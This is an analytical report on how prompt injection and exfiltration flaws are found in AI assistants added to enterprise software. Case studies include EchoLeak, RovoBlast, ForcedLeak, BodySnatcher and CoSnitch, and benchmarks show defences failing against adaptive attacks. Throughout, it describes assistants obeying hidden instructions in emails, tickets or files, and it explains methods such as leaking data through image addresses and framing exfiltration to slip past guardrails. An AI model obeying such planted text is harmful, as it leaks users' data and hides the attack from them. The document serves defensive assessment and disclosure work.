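# Judging the Security of AI Features Added to Existing Software: How Unknown Flaws Are Found and Why Outsiders See So Little

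## What an AI feature adds to a software product, and who can inspect it

An embedded AI feature is an assistant or agent that a vendor adds to a software product that already holds customers' data. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, answers questions using a company's email, calendar and documents. ServiceNow's Now Assist works inside software that companies use for support tickets and internal requests. Both rely on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives.

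A company that switches on an AI feature has to judge the vendor's security posture, meaning the state of the vendor's defences and practices as far as the evidence shows. It wants to know about vulnerabilities, or flaws, which are weaknesses that let someone break the product's security rules, whether or not anyone has used them yet. Good evidence is hard to get, partly because a language model does not behave like ordinary code and partly because the vendor usually runs the whole product on its own computers.

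### The path of a request

Suppose an employee opens Copilot in Outlook and asks for a summary of last week's messages about a supplier contract. The question goes to an orchestrator, the vendor's program that manages the steps between question and answer. According to Microsoft's documentation, it also coordinates safety checks throughout and logs the interaction. The orchestrator then looks for relevant material, a step called grounding. Microsoft describes this search as running through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to a customer's stored emails, chats and documents, and returning only items that the signed-in employee has permission to open. Copilot can search everything the employee could open, including files the employee has forgotten or never knew about.

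Next the orchestrator joins the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's question and the retrieved messages. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and generates an answer one token at a time. Some features also give the model tools, such as functions that send a message or update a record. To use one, the model generates text that names the tool and supplies its inputs. Ordinary code then carries out the call, typically with the employee's permissions, and adds the result to the sequence before the model continues.

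Last, the application displays the answer. If the answer contains an image address, a web browser will normally request the image without a click, and the address can carry data. Microsoft (2025) lists this, along with clickable links and tool calls, among the ways researchers have got data out of AI products. Each is an exit path, a route by which data the AI has read can leave the customer's control.

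### Indirect prompt injection

The text that reaches the model comes partly from the vendor, partly from the employee, and partly from emails that anyone could have sent. In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions into content that the AI will read, and the AI follows them as if the user had given them. In the example, an outsider could put such instructions in one of the emails about the contract. The attacker needs no account and no access to the assistant, only a way to get text into something it will read. White text on a white background will hide the instructions from the employee, though Microsoft notes that the attack needs no special format and works from a plain text file.

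*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. Databases accept commands in a language called SQL. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command with a marked gap for the visitor's text. The database engine handles commands and values differently, and it treats whatever fills the gap only as a value.

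A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It calculates a likely next token from all the tokens so far, including those in the system prompt, the question and the stranger's email. An instruction in the system prompt to treat the email as data is more text in the same sequence, so it can make the model less likely to follow commands in the email but can't guarantee that it won't.

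Vendors do make prompt injection less likely to succeed. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique marks outside text by putting random delimiters around it, inserting a special character between its words or encoding it, and the system prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything in text marked this way. A separate classifier scans for known kinds of injection. Microsoft calls these defences probabilistic, and contrasts them with deterministic ones, where ordinary code prevents a particular outcome whatever the model generates, for instance by blocking images from unapproved sites. Elsewhere Microsoft advises designers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to contain it.

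David C reaches a similar conclusion from the "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and thinks the sensible response is to limit what it can do. The post recommends, among other rules, reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The rule is sound, but it would make an email assistant much less useful. After reading a stranger's message, the assistant would have to lose access to the employee's files, and searching those files is much of what the customer bought it for.

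How often injection works depends heavily on the model and the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with AI companies and government institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack generally counted only if the model's final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent mail. A fake marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, and the user saw a summary that looked ordinary.

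Participants saw the conversation in advance, knew exactly which action to aim for and could watch the result. A real attacker would usually lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind. But a rate per attempt can understate the threat from a persistent attacker, who can send another email with almost no effort. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.5% per attempt, a hundred attempts give about a 39% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because an attack that fails with one wording will probably fail with close copies of it. Still, successes in the competition kept rising roughly in line with attempts.

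Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a broader Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, against 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In September 2026 Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. Results across the market are worse. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that without extra defences 19.6% of attack runs compromised the model on average, and that no model refused outright in more than 1% of cases. A customer therefore needs to know which model a feature uses and what defences surround it, and the vendor can change both.

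The security vendor Barracuda found phishing emails that targeted AI assistants as well as their human readers (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, had already shown that such an email can do real damage. It allowed one crafted message to extract internal data without the victim clicking anything (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

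### What the older product contributes

An AI feature added to existing email or ticketing software inherits permissions and interfaces designed years earlier for human users. A product built around AI from the start also faces prompt injection, but its designers can choose permissions and interfaces with a language model in mind.

An AI feature can make existing permission mistakes more harmful. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* says Copilot can refer only to work content that users are already allowed to access. How well this limit protects data depends on how carefully the customer has set its permissions. A salary spreadsheet that someone shared too widely years ago may do little harm while nobody knows where it is. But an assistant that searches by meaning can find it in seconds, for an employee or for an attacker whose instructions the assistant is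 following.

Adding an AI feature can also make old web code more dangerous. *SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, a firm that sells security products, describes an exploit chain of three weaknesses in Copilot, each making the next one usable. First, Copilot treated the search query in a link to Microsoft's own search page as instructions, so one click could make it search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image address. The other two weaknesses were of kinds web developers have known for years. The page displayed the answer while Copilot was still generating it, before the safety filter had neutralised the image. The page also trusted Microsoft's search engine Bing, which would fetch an outside address on request and so deliver the data to the attacker. Varonis argues that without the AI feature, an attacker could not have put the harmful content onto the page.

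The ServiceNow flaw depended on an old assumption about trust. Before ServiceNow had AI agents, it had Virtual Agent, a chatbot that could only follow paths set by its developers. Other programs, such as Slack, could pass messages to the chatbot through an interface. When ServiceNow added AI agents, it added new connections to that interface. AppOmni, another security vendor, found that these connections used the same secret credential at every customer and accepted an email address as proof of identity. AppOmni judged this a fairly minor problem by itself, since it let an impostor send the help desk a message under someone else's name. But messages sent through the interface could now also reach an AI agent that could create records in any table, and an outsider with no account could use that agent to create an administrator account.

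That attack did not require prompt injection. The agent carried out a request from someone the system had wrongly identified as an administrator. It asked for confirmation before each step, and the attacker, who could not see the question, waited a few seconds and sent a yes. Microsoft lists user approval among its defences against injection. Approval does help when an assistant has misread an email, but it gives no protection when the system has misidentified the person approving.

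### Hosted software and server-side fixes

Most embedded AI features are hosted software, which the vendor runs and customers reach through a browser or an app. The vendor can change the code at any time and can repair a flaw with a server-side fix, made on its own computers, which customers neither install nor see. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022) presents this as an advantage, and for safety it is one, because a repair reaches every user at once, outside the monthly update cycle, and no customer stays exposed by forgetting to install it.

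Outsiders have more trouble checking a repair when the software is hosted. With installed software, a researcher can keep the old version and compare it with the new one to see which lines the vendor changed, then judge whether the change removes the cause of the flaw or only blocks the reported attack. With hosted software, the researcher has no old version to compare. If an attack works one day and fails the next, the vendor may have repaired the flaw, adjusted a filter or switched to another model. Nothing may have changed at all, since a model's output varies by chance.

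Public records of flaws reflect the difference. A CVE is a public identifier and short record for one vulnerability. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the record for the ServiceNow flaw, lists numbered versions of the affected applications, which is useful to customers who run ServiceNow on their own machines. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-41105* (2026) concerns a flaw in a notification service that only Microsoft hosts, and it has a dash in place of the affected version. Until recently, cloud providers usually published nothing about a flaw unless customers had to act, as Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledged. It announced that Microsoft would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not have to act. The commitment does not cover flaws that Microsoft rates below critical.

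Many records also carry a CVSS score, which rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. The scoring involves judgement. Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 but still labelled it critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails*, an article in The Hacker News.

Researchers and vendors usually time publication through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed date. AppOmni reported the ServiceNow flaw on October 23, 2025. A week later, according to The Hacker News (2026), ServiceNow updated most of the instances it hosts and sent patches to customers who host their own. AppOmni says ServiceNow also emailed its customers that day. The public CVE record did not appear until January 12, 2026, 74 days after the fix.

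### Who can see what

Four parties might examine an embedded AI feature, and their access to it differs greatly. The table shows the usual arrangement for a hosted product.

| | Vendor | Customer | Independent researcher | Contracted auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source code** | All its own code, though perhaps not the internals of a model it buys in | Little beyond what the product displays | Code that reaches the browser or a test account | What the contract allows |
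| **Prompts and filters** | Full text and settings | The settings it controls | Only what testing reveals | What the contract allows |
| **Logs** | Internal records of the whole service | An audit log of its own users' activity | Logs of its own test account | Samples, if the contract allows |
| **Past flaw reports** | Every report received, published or not | Published advisories and direct notices | Published advisories and its own reports | Published advisories, and others if the contract allows |

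"Audit visibility" can mean either what the customer's audit log records or what an outside examiner may inspect. The audit log is a searchable record of who, or what, opened which data and when. For Copilot, Microsoft records the user, the time and the files or messages that Copilot accessed, and flags any injection it detected in them. A customer with excellent logs may still have no right to inspect any of the filters.

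Independent researchers find flaws even though they can see only part of a product, but they have to guess at some of the rest. ServiceNow lets administrators read many of the scripts in their own copy of the product, which is more than most hosted software allows. But it had hidden the code of some functions, so AppOmni's researcher had to work out what they probably did from the surrounding code. In a complaint reported by TechTarget, Amit Yoran, head of the security vendor Tenable, said Microsoft had cited data privacy to stop Tenable's researchers from going further once they reached the back end of its cloud. Yoran had a commercial interest in the argument. Microsoft's reason is also legitimate, since the back end of a shared service holds other customers' data, but the restriction prevents outsiders from establishing how far a flaw extended.

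The vendor's view is also incomplete. Its engineers can read every filter and every line of the system prompt, but they can't tell from these whether the model will follow instructions in an email that nobody has written yet. To find out, they have to attack the feature much as an outsider would, though they can make far more attempts and read the logs.

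## Tracing what the feature can read, do and send out

An assessment of an embedded AI feature starts with an inventory. To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs text of their own in front of the model, private data within the model's reach, and a way to get that data out. The programmer Simon Willison's name for this combination, which Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) adopts, is the "lethal trifecta". A customer can look for it before anyone has reported a flaw, by making five lists:

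1. every source of text that an outsider can write to and the model may read, including emails, forms, shared files, web pages and links that fill in the chat box
2. every store of private data the feature can read
3. every action it can take, such as changing a record or sending a message
4. every exit path, including those that ordinary code opens, as when a browser loads an image
5. the identity under which the feature acts (the signed-in user, say, or a shared service account) and how the product establishes that identity

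A route links one source of content from outsiders, one store of private data and one way to send data out. The assessor marks each route as open, closed or unknown. A route counts as closed only if ordinary code blocks it regardless of what the model generates, so a filter that catches most prompt injections leaves it open.

### A worked example

Suppose a company uses a help-desk product whose vendor has just added an AI assistant. Support staff use it to summarise tickets, find similar cases and draft replies. This hypothetical product is made of ordinary parts.

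| Outsiders can write to | The assistant can read | Data can leave through |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that become tickets | Ticket history | Images in an answer |
| A public web form | Customer records | Links in an answer |
| Ticket attachments | The internal staff guide | Automatic link previews |
| Comments on a public help forum | | Replies to customers |
| | | A chat channel shared with a contractor |

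Any source can combine with any store and any exit, which gives 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 routes. One of them runs from the web form to the customer records and out through an image address. The next table shows how single changes to this starting product affect the count.

| Change | Sources × stores × exits | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 |
| Add a tool that opens web pages | 5 × 3 × 6 | 90 |
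| Connect a staff mailbox, with permission to send | 5 × 4 × 6 | 120 |
| Close the contractor channel | 4 × 3 × 4 | 48 |
| Keep web-form text away from the assistant | 3 × 3 × 5 | 45 |
| Disconnect the customer records | 4 × 2 × 5 | 40 |
| Delete unapproved web addresses from all output | 4 × 3 × 2 | 24 |

The mailbox doubles the number of routes because it belongs on all three lists. Strangers can write to it, it holds private data, and it can send mail. Removing one entry from a list of *n* removes 1/*n* of the routes, so removing an entry from the shortest list, which in this product is the stores, eliminates the most. The address rule removes even more, 36 routes, by closing three exits. Under this rule, ordinary code deletes every web address that isn't on an approved list before any program displays or opens the output.

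The remaining 24 routes go through customer replies and the contractor's channel. These are harder to give up because a help desk has to reply to customers. Willison (2025) describes how Cato, a security vendor, demonstrated such a route against an Atlassian server that connects AI models to Atlassian's products. An outsider files a malicious support ticket, an employee uses an AI action on it, and the data ends up in the outsider's ticket, so an address rule would not affect the attack.

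Actions need a separate check, because an outsider can do damage without taking any data out. If the assistant can also close tickets, change contact details and issue refunds, then with four sources and three actions there are 12 more source-action pairs to check.

The assessor can begin by testing the twelve entries separately instead of staging all 60 attacks. This means planting a harmless instruction in each source, a fake record in each store, and an address on the company's own server in each exit that can carry one. If three sources, three stores and two exits are open, 18 routes need a full test. The full tests still matter because a vendor may scan attachments but not emails, or filter an answer only after the page has displayed it. The number of routes shows how much there is to check but is a poor measure of risk, since one open route to the customer records may matter more than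 all twenty to the staff guide.

### RovoBlast and a second route through Rovo

Rovo is Atlassian's AI assistant for products including Jira, which tracks tasks and tickets, and Confluence, which holds internal documents. Customers can connect it to more than 50 other platforms, and it is on by default for paying organisations. In August 2026, Varonis publicly disclosed a flaw in Rovo called RovoBlast.

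An outsider could reach Rovo through a web link, because Rovo accepted links that filled in its chat box and ran the text as if the user had typed it. If the link left out the organisation's identifier, Atlassian's site supplied the victim's default organisation. The attack needed only one click by a signed-in employee, who saw no warning that the question had come from somewhere else.

The researchers asked Rovo which data stores it could reach, and it listed Jira, Confluence, Bitbucket, Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, databases, uploaded files, web pages and archives. A model's description of its own access can be wrong, so an assessor should check such a list against the administrator's settings. The demonstrations support part of Rovo's list. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, Varonis extracted Confluence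 pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content that included personal data. Rovo acted with the victim's permissions, so the attack could reach only what that employee could open.

The two first-hand accounts describe different ways of sending data out. Varonis used ResearchAgent, a Rovo tool that browses arbitrary websites over several steps without supervision. *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, a report by loacker on Bugcrowd, a platform where researchers submit flaws to vendors for rewards, describes a simpler method. loacker got Rovo to put private data into the address of an image and fetch it. The prompt did not mention sending data out and presented the task as help with identifying a picture, which was enough to get past the model's guardrails. A video attached to the report shows the theft of a private API key, a secret that lets one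 program use another.

Atlassian received the report on November 4, 2025, and paid $6,000 for it in January. It deployed a server-side fix on July 8, 2026, 246 days after the report, whereas ServiceNow had repaired its flaw in a week. The finder confirmed that after Atlassian's fix, crafted links no longer ran on their own.

The fix closed one source, but a second security firm had meanwhile found another. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a document with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo does, but also adds ticket and document contents to an attacker's web address and opens it. Someone who returns to the chat later sees only the suggested ticket updates. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of vendors' AI features, traces the problem to a tool that opens any address, including one the model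 has just assembled.

The attack worked even with web search switched off for the whole organisation, because that setting disabled searching but not the tool for opening pages. The Hacker News (2026) adds that Atlassian's page about the setting does not say whether it covers requests to open pages. An administrator who had turned web search off could reasonably have assumed that data could not leave by this route.

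PromptArmor reported this route to Atlassian on May 23, 2026, and published its findings on August 5, saying that Rovo was still vulnerable and that Atlassian had stopped responding after assigning a case number. No other researcher had publicly reproduced the bypass by August 8, and The Hacker News found no confirmation of a fix. The Hacker News also disputes PromptArmor's description of the attack as zero-click, because the victim has to give Rovo the file. That objection is fair for an uploaded document but would be weaker for an unsolicited support ticket, which PromptArmor lists as another possible source.

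Atlassian told SecurityWeek that it was investing in further protections, that this class of attack affects the whole industry, and that customers should verify that content comes from a trusted source. Support staff can only partly follow that advice because their job is to read material from strangers. Checking the source is also harder when a link points to Atlassian's own website, as the RovoBlast link did.

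### Old weaknesses in Salesforce and ServiceNow

ForcedLeak, a vulnerability that the security firm Noma disclosed in September 2025, affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with customer records. The malicious text entered through Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns enquiries from a form on a company's public website into sales records. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), attackers could hide commands in the form's description field, which holds tens of thousands of characters.

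The commands did nothing until an employee asked the agent about that enquiry. Willison (2025) explains that the commands then made the agent look up other leads' email addresses and put them in the URL of an image. Salesforce had a content security policy, a list that tells the browser which sites a page may load material from. But Çelebi (2025) reports that one domain on the list had expired and anyone could buy it. A forgotten entry like this does little harm unless outsiders can put an image on the page, which the agent let them do.

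Noma rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce responded by securing the domain again and enforcing a list of trusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. A spokesperson told the trade site Salesforce Ben that the patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. But strangers can still write in the description field, because the form exists for that purpose, so a customer should still check which actions an agent can take after reading what they write.

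In the ServiceNow flaw that AppOmni named BodySnatcher, an outsider could pose as any user by giving an email address. Once the agent had created an administrator account, the attacker reset that account's password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in. The flaw involved no private store and no exit in the usual sense, so an assessor who counted only routes from text to data to exit would have missed it, although the lists of actions and identities would have pointed to it.

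The attack used an example agent that ServiceNow shipped with the product. The identifiers for this agent and the administrator role were the same at every customer, so the only customer-specific information the attacker needed was one administrator's email address. AppOmni found that any active agent could run through an internal workflow if the user had permission, although customers had generally understood that an agent could run only after someone deployed it to a chat channel. An inventory therefore has to include agents that nobody uses.

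MITRE's record rates the flaw 9.3 for severity and classes it as execution with unnecessary privileges. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. ServiceNow changed the shared credentials and removed the example agent. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, calls these "point-in-time fixes" because customers may have built equally powerful agents of their own. It recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever the product links an outside user to an account, which would have stopped BodySnatcher at its first step.

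### Design choices that remove routes

Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access its task requires. Varonis advises Rovo customers to disconnect unused integrations and keep legal, personnel and finance material out of its reach. In the help-desk example, the vendor could apply David C's rule and limit the assistant to the records of whoever sent the ticket it is handling. Instructions in the sender's email, form or attachment could then extract only that sender's own history and customer record, which would close 30 of the 60 routes. Staff could no longer use the assistant to find out how a colleague solved the same problem for someone else. The limit also depends on knowing who sent the ticket, and BodySnatcher shows that accepting an email address as proof is not enough.

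A vendor can also separate untrusted content from private data. One model, with no access to stores or tools, reads the ticket and picks one of, say, twelve categories. Ordinary code passes only the category to a second model that can read the records. The attacker's words never reach the second model, so at most they can make the first model pick the wrong category. Doing this for all four sources would remove all 60 routes, but the second model could no longer answer the customer's question. Most products therefore use labels around outside text or the injection detection that Noma recommended after ForcedLeak, neither of which closes the routes.

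Confirmation requires a person to approve an action before the model takes it. In RovoBlast, a screen showing the pre-filled question and asking whether to run it would have given the victim a chance to notice that something was wrong. For an outgoing request, the person needs to see the full address and the data in it, because "Open this page?" doesn't show what would be sent or where. Confirmation takes time, and people who approve dozens of harmless requests a day will probably stop reading them. It also gives no protection when the attacker can confirm the action, as in BodySnatcher.

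Blocking outbound requests usually removes the most routes for the least loss, but it is difficult to get right. ForcedLeak shows that someone has to maintain the approved list. In SearchLeak, the Copilot exploit chain, data left through a trusted service that would fetch outside addresses on request. A research tool is harder to restrict than image loading, because its purpose is to open unfamiliar pages. One compromise is to let it open only addresses that the user typed or a search returned, not ones the model assembled. If it may also follow links on pages it has opened, data could in principle still leak. An attacker's page could offer 26 links, one for each letter, with instructions to spell out a secret by opening the matching links in order. Each request would reveal one letter, so a ten-letter password would take ten requests. Willison admired how Anthropic had designed Claude's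 page-fetching tool to prevent this kind of theft, but in 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it.

### Signs that a vendor has not traced the routes

One such sign is when a question about injection gets an answer about permissions. In spring 2026, a volunteer expert on Atlassian's user forum considered whether hidden instructions in a file could trick Rovo. *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?* gave the short answer as no, partly because Rovo treats file contents as data and cannot bypass permissions. PromptArmor's attack contradicts the first claim, and it works without bypassing permissions because it steals data the user is already allowed to see. The post was not an official statement, and Atlassian's own note on connecting AI models to its products warns that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions".

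Other signs in the product may include links that run a question as soon as they are opened, a broadly named setting whose documentation doesn't say which requests it stops, and powerful example agents that are active by default. Off switches are also worth testing. Atlassian lets administrators block Rovo app by app, but The Hacker News points out that on a site with several Jira products, Rovo's search and chat stay available until the administrator has blocked Rovo in all of them.

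### What a customer cannot trace alone

Customers can do much of this work themselves. Atlassian's *Test drive Rovo with your organization* explains how organisations on its Premium and Enterprise plans can try Rovo on an isolated site with a subset of their data. In a June 2026 discussion on Atlassian Community, one customer described using several user accounts to check that Rovo found what each user should see and nothing they shouldn't. Such tests check what the feature can read, but not where it can send data. Some of the routes out are easy to inspect because the browser receives the content security policy with the page, so anyone can read the policy and look up who owns each domain.

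Requests sent from the vendor's servers are harder to trace because they never cross the customer's network. A tester can catch one by directing it to a server the customer controls, but only after guessing that the tool making the request exists. ServiceNow customers who tried to open the workflow behind BodySnatcher in the usual design tool got a security error. AppOmni's researcher used an administrator's ability to run scripts to reconstruct the workflow from raw data, which few customers have the skill to do. Even a customer who found the shared credential could not have learned from one copy of the product that every other customer had the same one.

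A failed test proves little because a model's output varies so much. For the routes still marked unknown, the customer has to ask the vendor for the full list of tools the model can call, the addresses its servers may contact on the model's behalf, the identity each tool uses, and the code that blocks each exit.

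## How unknown flaws are found and reported

Outside researchers found most of the flaws described so far, usually by attacking a product from an ordinary account. Vendors also search for flaws, using AI and red teams (groups that attack a product to find its weaknesses). Many also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The table shows what each method is good and bad at finding.

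| How a flaw comes to light | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers probing the live service | Routes that cross several parts of a product | Causes hidden on the vendor's servers |
| Bug bounties | Flaws that fit the programme's rules | Flaws that earn nothing |
| The vendor's red team | Flaws that take inside knowledge to spot | Parts of the product outside the team's assignment |
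| Automated attack search | Wordings that get past a model or filter | Weaknesses absent from the test set-up |
| AI review of code | Familiar kinds of programming error | How a model will respond to a new text |
| Accident | Failures that occur in ordinary use | Flaws that only a deliberate attack would trigger |
| Detection of a real attack | Flaws that criminals use | Attacks that leave no trace |

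### CoSnitch: asking Copilot about itself

CoSnitch is a chain of three flaws in the personal version of Microsoft Copilot. Researchers at the security vendor Varonis found the first flaw largely by asking Copilot how it worked, a method that *CoSnitch* (2026) calls "meta-hacking". They wanted a web link that would make Copilot run a question as soon as the page opened. Copilot first answered that this couldn't happen, because a user had to act before a question would run.

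The researchers used each of Copilot's refusals to learn about its design. They asked why the idea would fail and based their next question on the explanation, for instance asking what happens when a page loads with text already in the chat box. During one refusal, Copilot named an undocumented setting in the web address, described what it used to do, and listed the protections that had supposedly disabled it. The researchers built a link with that setting, and it ran their question immediately, without confirmation.

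The researchers had to build the link to test Copilot's answers, because a model can make up a setting that sounds real. Copilot had said that the setting existed but no longer worked, and the test showed that it still did. Varonis does not explain where the model got its information, which could have been public web pages or text supplied by Microsoft.

The other two flaws determined how much damage the link could do. Copilot could search a connected Gmail account, put what it found into a web address and fetch that address, much as Rovo could. A web page that Copilot summarised could also make it save an attacker's instruction in its permanent memory, which would affect later conversations even after the victim changed passwords. Microsoft gave the chain a CVE and a severity score of 8.8, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.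 Microsoft shipped the fix in August 2026, eight months after Varonis reported the problem.

Varonis's own account of CoSnitch describes researchers persisting through repeated refusals, so its claim that the AI exposed the weakness "during normal use" is exaggerated. But anyone with an account can use the method, which is to question an assistant about its links, tools and settings and then test the answers. It works only when the model happens to have accurate information about the product. A vendor could train the assistant to avoid such questions, which would make a flaw harder to find without fixing it.

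### A public attack on an email assistant

Researchers can find individual flaws this way, but customers also want to know how well a vendor's defences against prompt injection work in general. Vendors often answer with a success rate from a test, but the same test can make an assistant look safe or unsafe depending on how the testers count.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft challenge of the same name that invited the public to attack a simulated email assistant. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts. A participant wrote an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. To succeed, the email had to reach the model, get past the defences and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. On the last of four levels, that message had to contain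 a profit forecast from someone else's email. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which steps of their attack had worked, but they could not see the assistant's answers.

In the first phase, fewer than 1% of about 371,000 submissions succeeded completely. The researchers also counted how many of the teams that tried each task eventually solved it. Here are the results for the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini, the more resistant of the challenge's two models.

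| Defence | How it works | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | A separate model labels text as safe or as an injection | 60% |
| Spotlighting | The system marks outside text and tells the model not to obey it | 53% |
| TaskTracker | A detector looks for a change in the model's internal activity after it reads outside text | 44% |
| LLM judge | A second language model looks for injections | 32% |
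| All four together | An attack has to get past every one | 17% |

So one team in six beat all the defences at once, even though less than 1% of attempts succeeded. Similarly, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition succeeded 0.5% of the time, yet Dziemian and colleagues report that participants got it to perform 13 of the 37 harmful tasks at least once. A customer who hears that attacks succeed "less than 1% of the time" should ask how many attempts the testers made and how many separate goals they reached.

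The number of attempts also helps to compare defences. Successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before getting past the text classifier and 506 before getting past the LLM judge. These averages exclude teams that gave up, and the number of submissions varied enormously between teams. A vendor that monitors for repeated attempts would have more chances to notice an attacker who needs more of them.

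Combining defences worked better than any one defence because the emails that escaped the detectors were less likely to succeed. The detectors flagged about half of the emails that reached the assistant. About 12% of the flagged emails would have completed the attack if nothing had stopped them, compared with under 2% of those that escaped detection. Detectors could often recognise instructions that were plain enough to steer the assistant, and disguising the instructions made them less effective. Some emails still escaped detection and completed the attack by reading like a colleague asking for a quick favour, as many genuine work emails do.

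Microsoft then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase, in which nobody beat the full combination of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. That is encouraging, but the organisers can't say which change helped, because they had changed the classifier, the judge's instructions, the system prompt and several other things at once. They had also dropped the two levels in which the assistant searched for relevant emails.

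Attacks from the challenge also worked on other models without adjustment, succeeding 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 47% against the newer GPT-5 mini. They succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, whereas attacks in earlier benchmarks had succeeded against it less than 5% of the time. A model can do well by learning to recognise the few kinds of attack that a benchmark contains.

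### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that most published tests of defences are weak because the testers use either a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search method not adapted to the defence. A real attacker can study the defence first and change the attack until it works.

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Each automated attack repeatedly generated candidate texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to produce better candidates. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people.

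Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the rates first reported for most of them were near zero. The success rate against Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses, rose from as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks to more than 95% with adaptive ones. Of four detectors that screen text for injections, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

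Another defence, MELON, runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the material. If the model attempts the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material, not the user. The automated search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the design. Keeping the design secret therefore helped somewhat, but not enough to rely on.

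The researchers gave these attackers advantages that a criminal would often lack: plenty of computing power and, for attacks on detectors, a confidence score after each try, which a hosted product would not normally reveal. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a defence can withstand a determined attacker than of how often customers will be attacked. But vendors can't rule out determined attackers, and testing a fixed list of attacks doesn't show whether a defence would withstand them.

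People were better attackers than the automated search in 2025. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Automated attackers have improved since. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack by rewarding it for successful injections. Strong defences block nearly every early attempt, so the model has almost no successes to learn from. The researchers therefore changed the training to encourage variety and give rare successes more weight. Leading defences remained vulnerable across 13 benchmarks.

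By autumn 2026, attacks that people had written for the Gray Swan competition succeeded less than 1% of the time when replayed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. That figure doesn't measure how well the models resist new attacks. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such attacks in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker had to make a model perform an action unrelated to its task. In one, the model was booking a tutoring session, and the attacker had to make it record a set of health readings. Sixteen AI agents worked on each scenario, sharing notes and copying from one another's best attempts, with at most 320 tries between them.

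Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the study, succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 by the end. Attacks succeeded in at least 90 scenarios against each of three older Gemini models and three open-weight models, which anyone can download.

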